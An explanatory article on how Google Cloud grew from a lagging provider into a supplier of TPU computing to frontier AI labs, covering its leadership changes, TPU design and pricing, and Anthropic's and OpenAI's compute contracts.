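# How Google Cloud became a compute supplier to frontier AI labs

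## Google Cloud before the generative AI boom

Google Cloud is the division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that sells computing services and office software to other organisations. Along with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, it is one of three "hyperscalers", which run very large data centres around the world and rent them out. Since the generative AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Google Cloud has become a major supplier of computing power to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of these customers, most notably Anthropic, compete directly with Google's models. In 2018 the division was far smaller than its two main rivals and lost about 74 cents for every dollar of revenue.

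### What a cloud provider sells

A company that needs computers can buy them, house them and hire people to run them, or it can rent them over the internet from a cloud provider. The industry groups cloud services into layers. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provides processors, storage and networks, on which customers install their own software. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds ready-made tools, such as databases, or systems that run a customer's program without the customer having to manage a machine. Software as a service provides finished applications, such as email.

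Google Cloud's revenue comes mainly from Google Cloud Platform (GCP), which provides infrastructure and platform services, and Google Workspace, the office software called G Suite until 2020 (Alphabet, 2021). Alphabet reports their combined revenue, so the published figures overstate how much Google Cloud earns from renting out computing.

A cloud provider first spends money on buildings and servers (capital expenditure, or capex), then charges customers for what they use or signs contracts in which they commit to spending a certain amount. Accountants spread the cost of each server over its expected life, so a $12,000 server expected to last three years costs $4,000 a year whether or not customers use it. Profit depends on keeping the servers busy and spreading the fixed costs over many customers. It can be large at sufficient scale. AWS had an operating margin of 31% in the third quarter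 of 2018, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS retains cloud market leader status in Q3*, and Amazon's finance chief attributed much of that to efficient data centres.

Google entered the cloud market in 2008 with App Engine, which ran customers' web programs on Google's machines, provided they wrote the programs the way Google prescribed. Google began renting out plain machines only in 2012, six years after AWS. By then many businesses had built their systems on AWS.

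### How far behind Google was

Research firms agreed that Google trailed badly, though their estimates of the gap differed. Gartner (2019) ranked Google fourth in 2018 with 4.0% of the world market, behind Amazon with 47.8%, Microsoft with 15.5% and China's Alibaba with 7.7%. Gartner (2020) estimated that Google's revenue in this market grew 80% in 2019, to $2.4 billion, which raised its share to 5.3% but left it in fourth place.

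Synergy Research Group's *No Change at the Top as AWS Remains the Leading Public Cloud* (2018) ranked Google third and Alibaba fourth. AWS held 40% of the market, and the top three providers together held almost 65%. Computer Weekly's *Google declares report on alleged public cloud exit discussions ‘inaccurate’* reported that Synergy put Google's share at around 9% in late 2019.

Much of the difference comes from what each firm counted. Gartner's ranking covered only infrastructure, a market of $32.4 billion in 2018. Synergy added platform services, where Google had started out. Synergy Research Group's *Fourth Quarter Growth in Cloud Services Tops off a Banner Year* (2019) also gave a wider measure that included private clouds, which a provider hosts for a single customer. That market came to almost $70 billion, and Google's share was 7%, about the same as IBM's.

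Scope can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba still held third place when Gartner added platform services to its 2019 count. Both firms also had to estimate Google's cloud revenue, since Alphabet published no annual figure until February 2020. Alphabet then reported $5.8 billion for 2018, including office software. Synergy's estimate, seven per cent of $70 billion, comes to $4.9 billion. That would leave less than $1 billion for G Suite, so the estimate may have been too high. Even on Synergy's numbers, Amazon's public cloud business was more than four times the size of Google's.

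### Greene's build-up and the turmoil of 2018

Google had hardly any organisation for selling to businesses, and this explained the gap more than its engineering did. It already ran some of the largest data centres in the world for its search engine and video site. In November 2015 it put Diane Greene in charge of selling to businesses. Greene was a Google board member who had co-founded VMware, whose software lets one physical computer do the work of several. Google merged its scattered business products under her, including GCP and its office software, as Darrow reported in *Google Names Diane Greene to Lead Its Cloud Business* (2015).

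Greene later told Lyons (2022), in *Diane Greene, Part 2*, that the cloud business was rudimentary when she arrived. The salespeople sat with the advertising business. Google's standard contracts protected Google, which was normal for a consumer service but unacceptable to a bank. The product lacked audit logs (records of who did what on a system) and the storage and networking that large companies expected. Google nearly lost Snapchat, then its biggest cloud customer, because of such gaps. Greene's team built the missing features and set up Google's first professional services group, which helps customers install and use what they buy. It also recruited former technology chiefs from other companies to talk to customers' executives, and organized sales by industry.

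Greene also courted partners, the outside firms that resell and install cloud services. In CRN's *Google Partners Like What They're Seeing From Cloud Chief Diane Greene*, one partner credited her with "bringing partners to the forefront". Google Cloud had begun with two significant customers, Spotify and Snapchat, and by late 2018 its customers included HSBC, Disney and Verizon, according to ITPro's *A retrospective on Diane Greene's tenure as Google Cloud CEO*. Its share on Synergy's wider measure rose from 4% to 7%. Greene told Lyons that annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion to $8 billion in three years. The $8 billion figure is somewhat too high, because revenue in the last quarter of 2018 was $1.7 billion, or $6.8 billion a year, and Google announced the $8 billion figure in July 2019, after Greene had left.

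In February 2018, Google said that its cloud division was taking in more than $1 billion a quarter. That month it also began renting out its own AI chips, called TPUs. In March, Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. Google had signed the 18-month contract in September 2017. According to The Intercept (2018), Google executives played it down as a $9 million deal, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

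By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter, according to Shane and Wakabayashi (2018). By June more than 4,000 had signed and at least a dozen had resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1 Greene told the cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

Even the hoped-for $250 million from Maven was only about 4% of the division's 2018 revenue. The greater loss was access to the government market, where Amazon and Microsoft were already strong. After the protest, Google adopted company-wide AI principles that included a ban on developing weapons, and it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. *Google Cloud names Thomas Kurian to replace CEO Diane Greene* (Dave, 2018) noted that the principles narrowed the pool of possible customers.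 However, Google cited its lack of certifications for handling sensitive data as a reason for the withdrawal, so the protest was probably not the only obstacle.

Greene announced the handover in November 2018, saying she had originally planned to stay two years, not three. ITPro relayed reports, based on unnamed sources, that her exit followed disputes with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over Maven and acquisitions.

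### What Kurian changed

Greene's successor, Thomas Kurian, had spent 22 years at the database company Oracle, where he rose to run product development. He had left in September after reported disagreements with Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, over the company's cloud business. According to Bloomberg's *Google Cloud CEO to leave; former Oracle exec to step in* (2018), Kurian would join on November 26 and Greene would remain chief executive through January.

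Kurian started by hiring. Within a year the division had recruited senior sales executives from Salesforce, SAP and Microsoft and built up functions such as compliance and distributor relations, Lashinsky and Pressman reported in *Why Google Cloud Needs to Get Less Googley* (2019). Robert Enslin, who came from SAP, took charge of the sales teams. Kurian was also looking for specialists in fields such as finance and healthcare, Vanian reported in *Google Cloud’s New Boss on Engineering Google into Enterprise Products* (2019).

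In November 2019 Kurian explained the new sales approach to reporters in London, in remarks that Computer Weekly published. A bank's technology chief would now deal with a salesperson who sold only to banks. Salespeople would discuss a customer's business problem before discussing machines, and would track which products each customer used and which customers were leaving. A group of economists called Value Engineering would estimate what a project was worth to the customer and set a price for a successful outcome, instead of following the usual practice of charging by the number of processor cores used.

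It is hard to say how much of the later growth these changes explain. Revenue growth rose from 44% in 2018 to 53% in 2019, but the evidence for the changes comes largely from Kurian, and selling by industry had begun under Greene. Large companies also take a long time to choose a cloud provider and move their systems, so part of the 2019 revenue must have come from customers Greene's team had won. Kurian seems to have enlarged and professionalised a sales operation that Greene had started from almost nothing.

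### The reported 2023 deadline

In December 2019 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google Cloud had to pass Amazon or Microsoft by 2023 or risk losing funding. According to the article, leaders including Pichai, Alphabet's finance chief Ruth Porat and its then chief executive Larry Page set this target after a months-long debate in early 2018 about whether Google could win in cloud computing at all. They discussed leaving the market but rejected the idea. Page reportedly considered a distant third place unacceptable, according to CNBC's *Google Reportedly Set A Goal Of Being A Top-Two Cloud Player*, and the leaders set a five-year capital spending budget of $20 billion, partly to reach the goal.

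Google called the report "simply not accurate" in a statement to SiliconANGLE (*Google denies report it considered quitting cloud computing business*, 2019). It gave Computer Weekly a narrower denial, of "these conversations from 2018". The Information relied on one person with direct knowledge for the debate about quitting, but had several sources for the 2023 target. The target is therefore better supported, though neither claim has public confirmation.

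Google then hired Kurian and expanded the sales force, which at least fits a plan to catch up. The reported budget works out at $4 billion a year, which is modest next to the $25.1 billion that Alphabet as a whole spent on property and equipment in 2018. Google did not reach the top two by 2023, but Alphabet kept funding the division.

SiliconANGLE also quoted Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who thought Google's best chance lay instead in businesses adopting AI. The sooner they did, he argued, the better Google would do, because of its strength in machine learning, data and networking. He was sure they would adopt it but didn't know when.

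### Revenue and losses up to 2022

Alphabet (2020) first reported annual revenue for the cloud division, with figures going back to 2017. A year later, Alphabet added operating results from 2018 onwards. The last two rows of the table use the figures originally published in its releases for 2021 and 2022.

| Year | Revenue | Growth | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
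| 2017 | $4.1 billion | – | not published | – |
| 2018 | $5.8 billion | 44% | $4.3 billion | 74 cents |
| 2019 | $8.9 billion | 53% | $4.6 billion | 52 cents |
| 2020 | $13.1 billion | 46% | $5.6 billion | 43 cents |
| 2021 | $19.2 billion | 47% | $3.1 billion | 16 cents |
| 2022 | $26.3 billion | 37% | $3.0 billion | 11 cents |

Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, but its loss also grew. In 2020 revenue rose by $4.1 billion and costs by $5.1 billion. This is common in a fast-growing cloud business because the costs come first. A new data centre costs money from the day it opens but fills up gradually. A new salesperson draws a salary for months before closing a large contract, and the customer may then take years to move its systems across. Greene told Lyons that each year's group of customers adds to the revenue from earlier groups. Spending can still exceed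 income while the provider keeps expanding its capacity and sales force for the next group.

The pattern reversed in 2021, when revenue rose by $6.1 billion and costs by only $3.6 billion. Part of the improvement came from an accounting change. In January 2021 Alphabet began assuming that its servers would last four years instead of three, and certain network equipment five years instead of three. This cuts the yearly expense recorded for a $12,000 server from $4,000 to $3,000. Alphabet expected the change to improve its 2021 operating result by about $2.1 billion across the whole company, but did not state the cloud division's share. The division's loss shrank by $2.5 billion that year, so the change, which affected costs but not revenue, may explain a good deal of the improvement.

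Alphabet could carry such losses for so long because its other businesses, chiefly advertising, were so profitable. Google Services, the segment that contains search and YouTube, earned an operating profit of $54.6 billion in 2020, almost ten times Google Cloud's loss that year. Google Cloud reported its first profitable quarter at the start of 2023.

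## How Google's AI chips were opened to outsiders

In February 2018, Google Cloud began renting out tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for its own AI work. Most companies ran their AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which came mainly from Nvidia and could be bought by any cloud provider. TPUs were available only from Google. At first, customers rented them one small board at a time, in Google's data centres. By late 2026, they could rent thousands of linked TPUs, and some were buying complete TPU machines for their own buildings.

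### How a TPU works

Google started its tensor processing unit (TPU) project in 2013, after projecting that its data centres would have to double in capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers designed and installed the first TPU in 15 months. The chip went into service in 2015 and handled only inference, the running of trained models. Google kept buying GPUs for training.

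A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products, so most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The first TPU did this with a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, or 65,536. The chip loads a weight into every multiplier, then the input numbers move across the grid from the left, one cell at each tick of the clock. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its weight and adds the result to a running total, which moves down to the next cell until the finished total comes out at the bottom. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per tick, so at 700 million ticks a second the grid can perform about 92 trillion operations a second.

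This arrangement saves energy because reading from a large memory takes much more power than doing arithmetic. The chip reads each input once and uses it 256 times as the input crosses the grid. It keeps intermediate results in 28 megabytes of on-chip memory. It lacks most of the circuitry that helps a general-purpose processor predict its next instruction or handle several tasks at once, so control circuits take up just 2% of its area.

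The TPU ran six of Google's own inference programs about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU, on an average weighted by how much Google used each program. The conditions favored the TPU because Google's services had to answer within milliseconds. On one program, that limit reduced the K80 to 37% of its maximum speed and the TPU to 80% of its own.

But the grid is efficient only when it is full. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from slower memory outside the chip, and one ran at 3% of the chip's peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. A bigger grid would not have helped, because a 600-by-600 matrix takes nine steps on a 256-wide grid and four on a 512-wide one, but each of those four takes four times as long.

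A GPU instead spreads its work over many small processors. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has 108 of them, while the TPU of the same year has two large cores. The GPU runs irregular programs better and can also handle graphics and scientific simulations. A TPU is less flexible, which allows the chip to be smaller and use less power on models that are mostly large matrix multiplications, as today's language models are.

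### Linking thousands of chips

Training a large model takes many chips, which must constantly exchange results. From the second generation onwards, Google built the links between chips into the TPU itself. A set of TPUs connected by this dedicated network is called a pod. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth-generation pod, which joins 4,096 chips. Each chip connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite ends are joined. Each rack holds a cube of 64 chips wired with ordinary cables, and optical fibres connect the 64 racks through switches that steer the light with tiny mirrors.

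The mirrors matter because something in a machine this size is usually broken. Every four chips depend on a host computer, so a full pod has 1,024 hosts. If each host works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all of them work at once only about 36% of the time. The optical switches let Google bypass a faulty rack and connect a spare. The whole optical network accounts for less than 5% of the pod's cost and less than 3% of its power.

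The same switches suit a rental business. Google can assemble a customer's share of a pod, called a slice, from whichever racks are idle, and can cut the network connection between one customer's slice and another's. It can also start using each rack as soon as it is installed. The previous generation's pods could not be used until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place.

### The beta of February 2018

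The service that opened to outsiders on 12 February 2018 was much more modest. A Cloud TPU was a single board with four second-generation chips and 64 gigabytes of memory. Google gave its peak speed as 180 teraflops, or 180 trillion calculations a second, and charged $6.50 an hour. Supplies were limited, and customers had to apply for a quota. They also had to write their models in TensorFlow, Google's own AI software, and some TensorFlow functions did not work yet. *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (Oh, 2018) noted that the service did not yet support model parallelism, the splitting of one model over several chips. Customers therefore could not train a model too large for one chip's 16 gigabytes of memory.

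On paper the price was good. Google rented out Nvidia's P100 GPU for $1.46 an hour, with a peak of about 21 teraflops, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud TPU for Machine Learning Acceleration is Now Available in Beta*. The comparison per teraflop-hour, meaning one teraflop of peak speed for one hour, is:

- Cloud TPU: $6.50 ÷ 180 = 3.6 cents
- P100: $1.46 ÷ 21 = 7.0 cents

The TPU thus cost about half as much, but the P100 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Feldman (2018), in *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*, gave the newer V100's speed as about 120 teraflops and expected Google to offer it soon. The analyst Karl Freund calculated that the TPU cost roughly 33% more than the V100 per unit of performance, SiliconANGLE reported in *Google’s TPU chips for AI are now available on its public cloud* (2018).

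Peak figures are a poor guide to real speed. They assume that every multiplier is always busy, but the first TPU averaged only 23% of its peak across Google's six programs. They also depend on the precision of the numbers used. The P100 reaches 21 teraflops with 16-bit numbers but only about 10 with 32-bit ones, and Google did not specify the format behind its 180-teraflop figure. Among later chips, the A100 has a peak 13% higher than the fourth-generation TPU's. Yet in MLPerf, a set of standard tasks on which chip makers submit results, the TPUs ran 1.15 times as fast as the same number of A100s on a language model and 1.67 times as fast on an image model.

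The cost of finishing a given job is a fairer measure. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that one Cloud TPU could train a standard image-recognition model in 24 hours for under $200. Renting the TPU for that long at $6.50 an hour would account for $156 of the total.

In *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018), AI Impacts, a research group that studies trends in AI, assumed that a customer would rent the board continuously for three years, at a total cost of $171,000. Each dollar then buys 1.05 billion calculations a second, which AI Impacts judged uncompetitive with the cheapest GPUs and even with the cheapest cloud computing. The P100 at Google's price does worse by this method, at about 0.55 billion, so AI Impacts must have had cheaper options in mind. Comparing a rented board with a bought GPU is also inexact, since the buyer still has to house the GPU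 and pay for its electricity. On balance, the 2018 price was attractive only to a customer already committed to Google Cloud.

Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy raised concerns beyond price, telling SiliconANGLE that TPUs were fine for experiments but not for production work, and that choosing them locked customers into Google Cloud and TensorFlow.

### From single boards to pods

Google took the first big step towards frontier training in 2019, when it opened whole pods to customers in a public beta. In *Google’s scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods*, Stone announced pods of more than 1,000 third-generation chips, which customers could rent whole or in slices. One customer, Recursion Pharmaceuticals, cut a training run from over 24 hours on its own machines to 15 minutes.

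Pods also added model parallelism, which the first beta lacked. The simplest way to use many chips is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different batch of examples, but this works only if the model fits on one chip. With model parallelism, several chips split each large multiplication. A third method, pipeline parallelism, gives each chip a few of the model's layers. Frontier labs generally combine all three.

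Later pods grew much larger:

| Generation | Introduced | Chips per pod | Peak petaflops per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 256 | 11.5 |
| v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | 126 |
| v4 | 2020 | 4,096 | 1,126 |
| Ironwood (seventh) | 2025 | 9,216 | 42,500 |
| 8t, for training | 2026 | 9,600 | 121,000 |
| 8i, for inference | 2026 | 1,152 | 11,600 |

A petaflop is 1,000 teraflops. The totals for v3, v4 and 8i are each chip's peak multiplied by the number of chips. The 8i figures come from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* and StorageReview. The last column exaggerates the progress, because the v4 figure is for calculations on 16-bit numbers and the 8t and 8i figures are for simpler calculations on 4-bit numbers. The table omits the fifth and sixth generations. Google says the largest fifth-generation pod had 8,960 chips.

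In 2026 Google split its TPU design in two for the first time, with the 8t for training models and the 8i for running them. Training needs as much arithmetic as possible, while a model answering users spends much of its time fetching weights and other data from memory, which had also slowed the first TPU. The 8i therefore has about a fifth less peak speed than the 8t but a third more main memory and three times as much memory on the chip. Vahdat said in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google designed both chips with its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Outside customers are thus renting chips that Google designed around its own Gemini models.

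### Software and the cost of switching

Feldman had warned in 2018 that the plan would work only if Google supported more than TensorFlow. Google has since added support for JAX and PyTorch, two other widely used frameworks, or toolkits for writing models. JAX is Google's own and suits very large groups of chips. PyTorch came from Meta and is the usual choice of developers who work on GPUs. The XLA compiler translates code from either framework into TPU instructions. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also lists TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch programs without making developers learn a TPU-specific language, and versions of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving finished models.

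These tools make it easier to move off GPUs, but engineers still have to replace any code written specifically for Nvidia's chips, check that the model learns as it did before, and work out again how to divide it among the chips. The way the model is divided can greatly affect training speed. When Google searched for the best way to train a language model on 512 fourth-generation TPUs, the result ran 2.3 times as fast as a novice's set-up. Even an expert's set-up for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could be made 1.2 times as fast. A newcomer could easily lose more to poor tuning than it saves on price.

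Such a move mostly takes engineers' time, and companies rarely publish how much. Google prefers to advertise the gains. Lightricks, which makes video software, completed 40% more training steps a day after rewriting its code in JAX, but Google's account omits how long the rewriting took. The work is much the same for a customer with 100 chips as for one with 100,000, which favours the largest users, especially frontier labs.

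### Testing Google's claims about price and payback

In September 2026 Kurian told investors that Google's AI servers as a whole paid for themselves in less than two years. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud CEO* that Kurian also said the payback period for Google's own chips was half that of GPUs. Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, took this to mean that TPU servers pay for themselves within a year.

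That doesn't follow. The two-year figure covers TPUs and GPUs together, so it lies somewhere between their separate payback periods. If Google spends equal amounts on each and the combined figure is exactly two years, TPU servers would take a year and a half and GPU servers three years. Payback also measures Google's return, so a high rental price shortens it. TPUs could pay back faster just because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them, even if they are no cheaper for the customer. Outsiders can't check the claim without knowing Google's costs.

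정 (2026) reports in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* that Kurian cited a 2.7-fold gain in performance for the money in training and an 80% gain in inference. According to Vahdat's announcement, the 80% compares the 8i with Google's previous generation, not with Nvidia's chips. Some customers also report savings. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, ran its research 2 to 4 times as fast at 30% lower cost, but those figures come from Google's own product page.

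Tom's Hardware judged that a single current Nvidia GPU is faster than a single TPU, but that Google leads at the scale of a pod because Nvidia's closest equivalent links at most 576 chips. Its comparison uses specifications rather than measured results. The MLPerf figures for the fourth-generation TPU are better evidence because they come from a shared test, on which the A100 also used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. But Google made the comparison, and Nvidia had already announced the A100's successor when Google published it. None of the 2026 figures comes from an independent test of an eighth-generation TPU against a current GPU. In mid-November Google Cloud still listed the 8t and 8i as "coming soon", so most outsiders could not yet rent one to test.

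Google still uses GPUs alongside TPUs to run its own models, and it rents out Nvidia's newest systems. That large labs are willing to sign up for TPUs is some evidence that the price is attractive, but high-end GPUs are scarce, so the labs may also be taking whatever chips they can get.

### Selling TPUs outside Google's data centres

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google would consider selling TPUs to AI labs, financial firms and users of scientific supercomputers. Google sells the chips as part of a "TPU system", which also includes networking, compilers and other software. It made the first deliveries to customers' own data centres by the end of June, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) reported that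 by then Google was also courting "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that had built their businesses around Nvidia's chips.

Selling TPUs lets Google supply more of them than its own data centres can house and power, because the buyer provides the building, electricity and financing. Vahdat named electric power as a limit on data centres, alongside the supply of chips. Some customers also want the machines close to their data. But Google can't use the systems it sells, and Pichai said in July that Google's first priority was the computing it needed to compete at the frontier.

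The biggest of these ventures is Crux AI, which Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced in May 2026 and launched in September. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a former Google executive, runs it, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026). Crux buys TPUs and rents them out, and it plans to have 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027. (The industry measures large data centres by the power they draw.) According to The Information's *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*, Blackstone promised $5 billion to buy the chips, which is only the owners' share of the money. Faisal (2026) reported in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* that Crux also has a $22 billion loan, secured on the chips and on its customers' contracts, and has asked banks to raise it to as much as $29 billion.

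Crux had no capacity running when it asked for the larger loan. Its data centres have already been delayed, which 格隆汇's *谷歌黑石投资的CruxAI 数据中心项目延期* (2026) attributed to failed projects, infrastructure shortages and a freeze on new data centres in Texas, though Crux kept its 2027 target. Crux may also depend heavily on Meta. Faisal's *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (2026) reported that in early December Meta was close to leasing 375 megawatts, three-quarters of the planned capacity, for five years, but the two companies had not yet signed.

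Oracle, Kurian's former employer, will offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027. The October announcement made it the first large cloud provider besides Google to do so, according to *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026). The TPUs will connect to each other through Google's links and optical switches, and to the rest of the data centre through Oracle's network. *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed the price, capacity or TPU models. Until they do, it is hard to tell whether Oracle will be a major outlet for TPUs or will just add them to a range of chips that is also due to include some from Cerebras and OpenAI.

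In late October, Kurian said that Google had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026). Less than two weeks later, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) put the number at "nearly 100", including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Neither Kurian nor Vahdat explained who counts as a customer, so the true figure could be on either side of 100. That is a small number for a chip that anyone has been able to rent since 2018, which suggests that the business depends on a few very large users.

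## The contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs

AI labs were renting computers from Google years before the AI boom, though not always ones with TPUs. In 2018 OpenAI said it was using Google Cloud to train OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It used 256 Nvidia P100 GPUs for training and 128,000 CPU cores, mostly to run copies of the game, so that the system could play about 180 years of Dota against itself every day. A year later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider.

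Cohere, a Canadian start-up co-founded by a former Google researcher, was among the early labs to rely on TPUs. In November 2021 it signed a multi-year agreement to train its language models on Cloud TPUs and run them there for customers.

### The search for capacity after ChatGPT

The success of ChatGPT increased labs' need for chips, because competitors wanted to train larger models and answering each user's question also took computing power. Nvidia's best GPUs were scarce throughout 2023. Microsoft had partnered closely with OpenAI, so other labs turned to Google and Amazon, which both had their own chips.

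Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, named Google Cloud its preferred cloud provider in February 2023. Google was to build clusters of TPUs and GPUs for Anthropic, and reportedly invested about $300 million for roughly a tenth of the company. That November, Anthropic agreed to use Google's v5e TPUs to serve its Claude models. By then Amazon had promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and had become its main cloud provider.

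Among smaller labs, Midjourney trained its image generator on TPUs, and Character.AI used them for its chatbots. In 2024 Apple disclosed that it had trained its main server model on 8,192 fourth-generation TPUs and a smaller model for phones on 2,048 fifth-generation ones. Meta reportedly agreed in August 2025 to spend more than $10 billion with Google Cloud over six years. It was a conventional cloud contract for servers, storage and networking, unlike the TPU lease that Meta was negotiating with Crux AI in late 2026.

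### Anthropic's million chips and the gigawatts that followed

Anthropic's October 2025 agreement was far larger. It gave the lab access to up to one million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A million chips would fill more than 100 pods of Ironwood TPUs. The capacity was due to come online in 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps turn Google's TPU designs into finished products, for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs starting in 2027. Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, and Tom's Hardware reported that this came on top of the gigawatt already due in 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes Broadcom's warning that Anthropic's use of the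 capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", so the sale is not guaranteed.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April. Demand for its coding and office tools surprised the company and left it scrambling to find compute suppliers, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

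Anthropic trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, but it has not published the split between training and running on each. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing overall in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

### What Anthropic owes

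As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed a minimum commitment to Google of about $114.5 billion in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American law requires before such a sale, published on 26 October. An amended version a week later raised the figure to $121.3 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The increase probably reflects changes to the underlying contract, which Anthropic and Google signed in March and kept amending through October. The next amendment to the filing, on 10 November, left the figure unchanged, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Adding it Up*.

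Anthropic has two other large commitments that involve TPUs, and they are easy to confuse with this one:

| Commitment | Amount | Period | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending on Google's cloud | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google |
| Leases of TPUs through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | five years | Broadcom |
| Further TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Google and other suppliers |

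Together these amounts exceed $400 billion, but only the first is a firm commitment to Google Cloud. The last is Anthropic's own estimate, which the company leaves out of its table of contractual obligations because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives, at what price, and how Anthropic deploys it.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent on Anthropic's new five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. If these are the same leases as those in the $161.2 billion figure, interest could explain the difference. At an interest rate of 9%, five equal yearly payments totalling $161.2 billion are worth about $125 billion today.

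Earlier, in May, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) had relayed a much higher figure for Google, from a story in The Information that said Anthropic would spend $200 billion over five years. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that this figure and the lower one may not cover the same agreements. The $200 billion might, for example, include some of the capacity due from 2028, but Anthropic has not reconciled the two figures.

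### If Anthropic uses less

The $121.3 billion is about $16.5 billion a year. Anthropic owes the full amount whether or not it uses the capacity, and must cover any shortfall with a payment called a true-up. If it had bought only $100 billion of services by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion. Zinner notes that the contract allows some adjustments and exceptions.

Even if Anthropic uses less compute, it can end the agreement only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports the same condition in the November amendment. Anthropic's other contracts are easier to end. It can cancel parts of its Microsoft agreement if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity, and after an initial period either side can end the SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice.

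The terms therefore shift most of the risk of weak demand from Google to Anthropic. Google still bears the risk that Anthropic can't pay. For the Google contract alone, that risk looks small for now, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $17.0 billion, would cover an average year's minimum. But Google is one of many creditors, and Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The amount due in those 12 months is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

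Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It received another $91.6 billion from its share offering in November, so it can pay its suppliers for a good while even if growth slows. Its ability to pay in later years is less certain, because about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) called this a mismatch between what the company has promised to buy and what its customers have promised to pay.

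### OpenAI's return to Google

OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft ended in January 2025, and by that summer OpenAI was a Google Cloud customer again. The press reported in June that OpenAI and Google had reached a deal in May. In July OpenAI listed Google among the suppliers it uses to run ChatGPT, so at least part of the capacity was for inference. Neither company disclosed the size of the deal.

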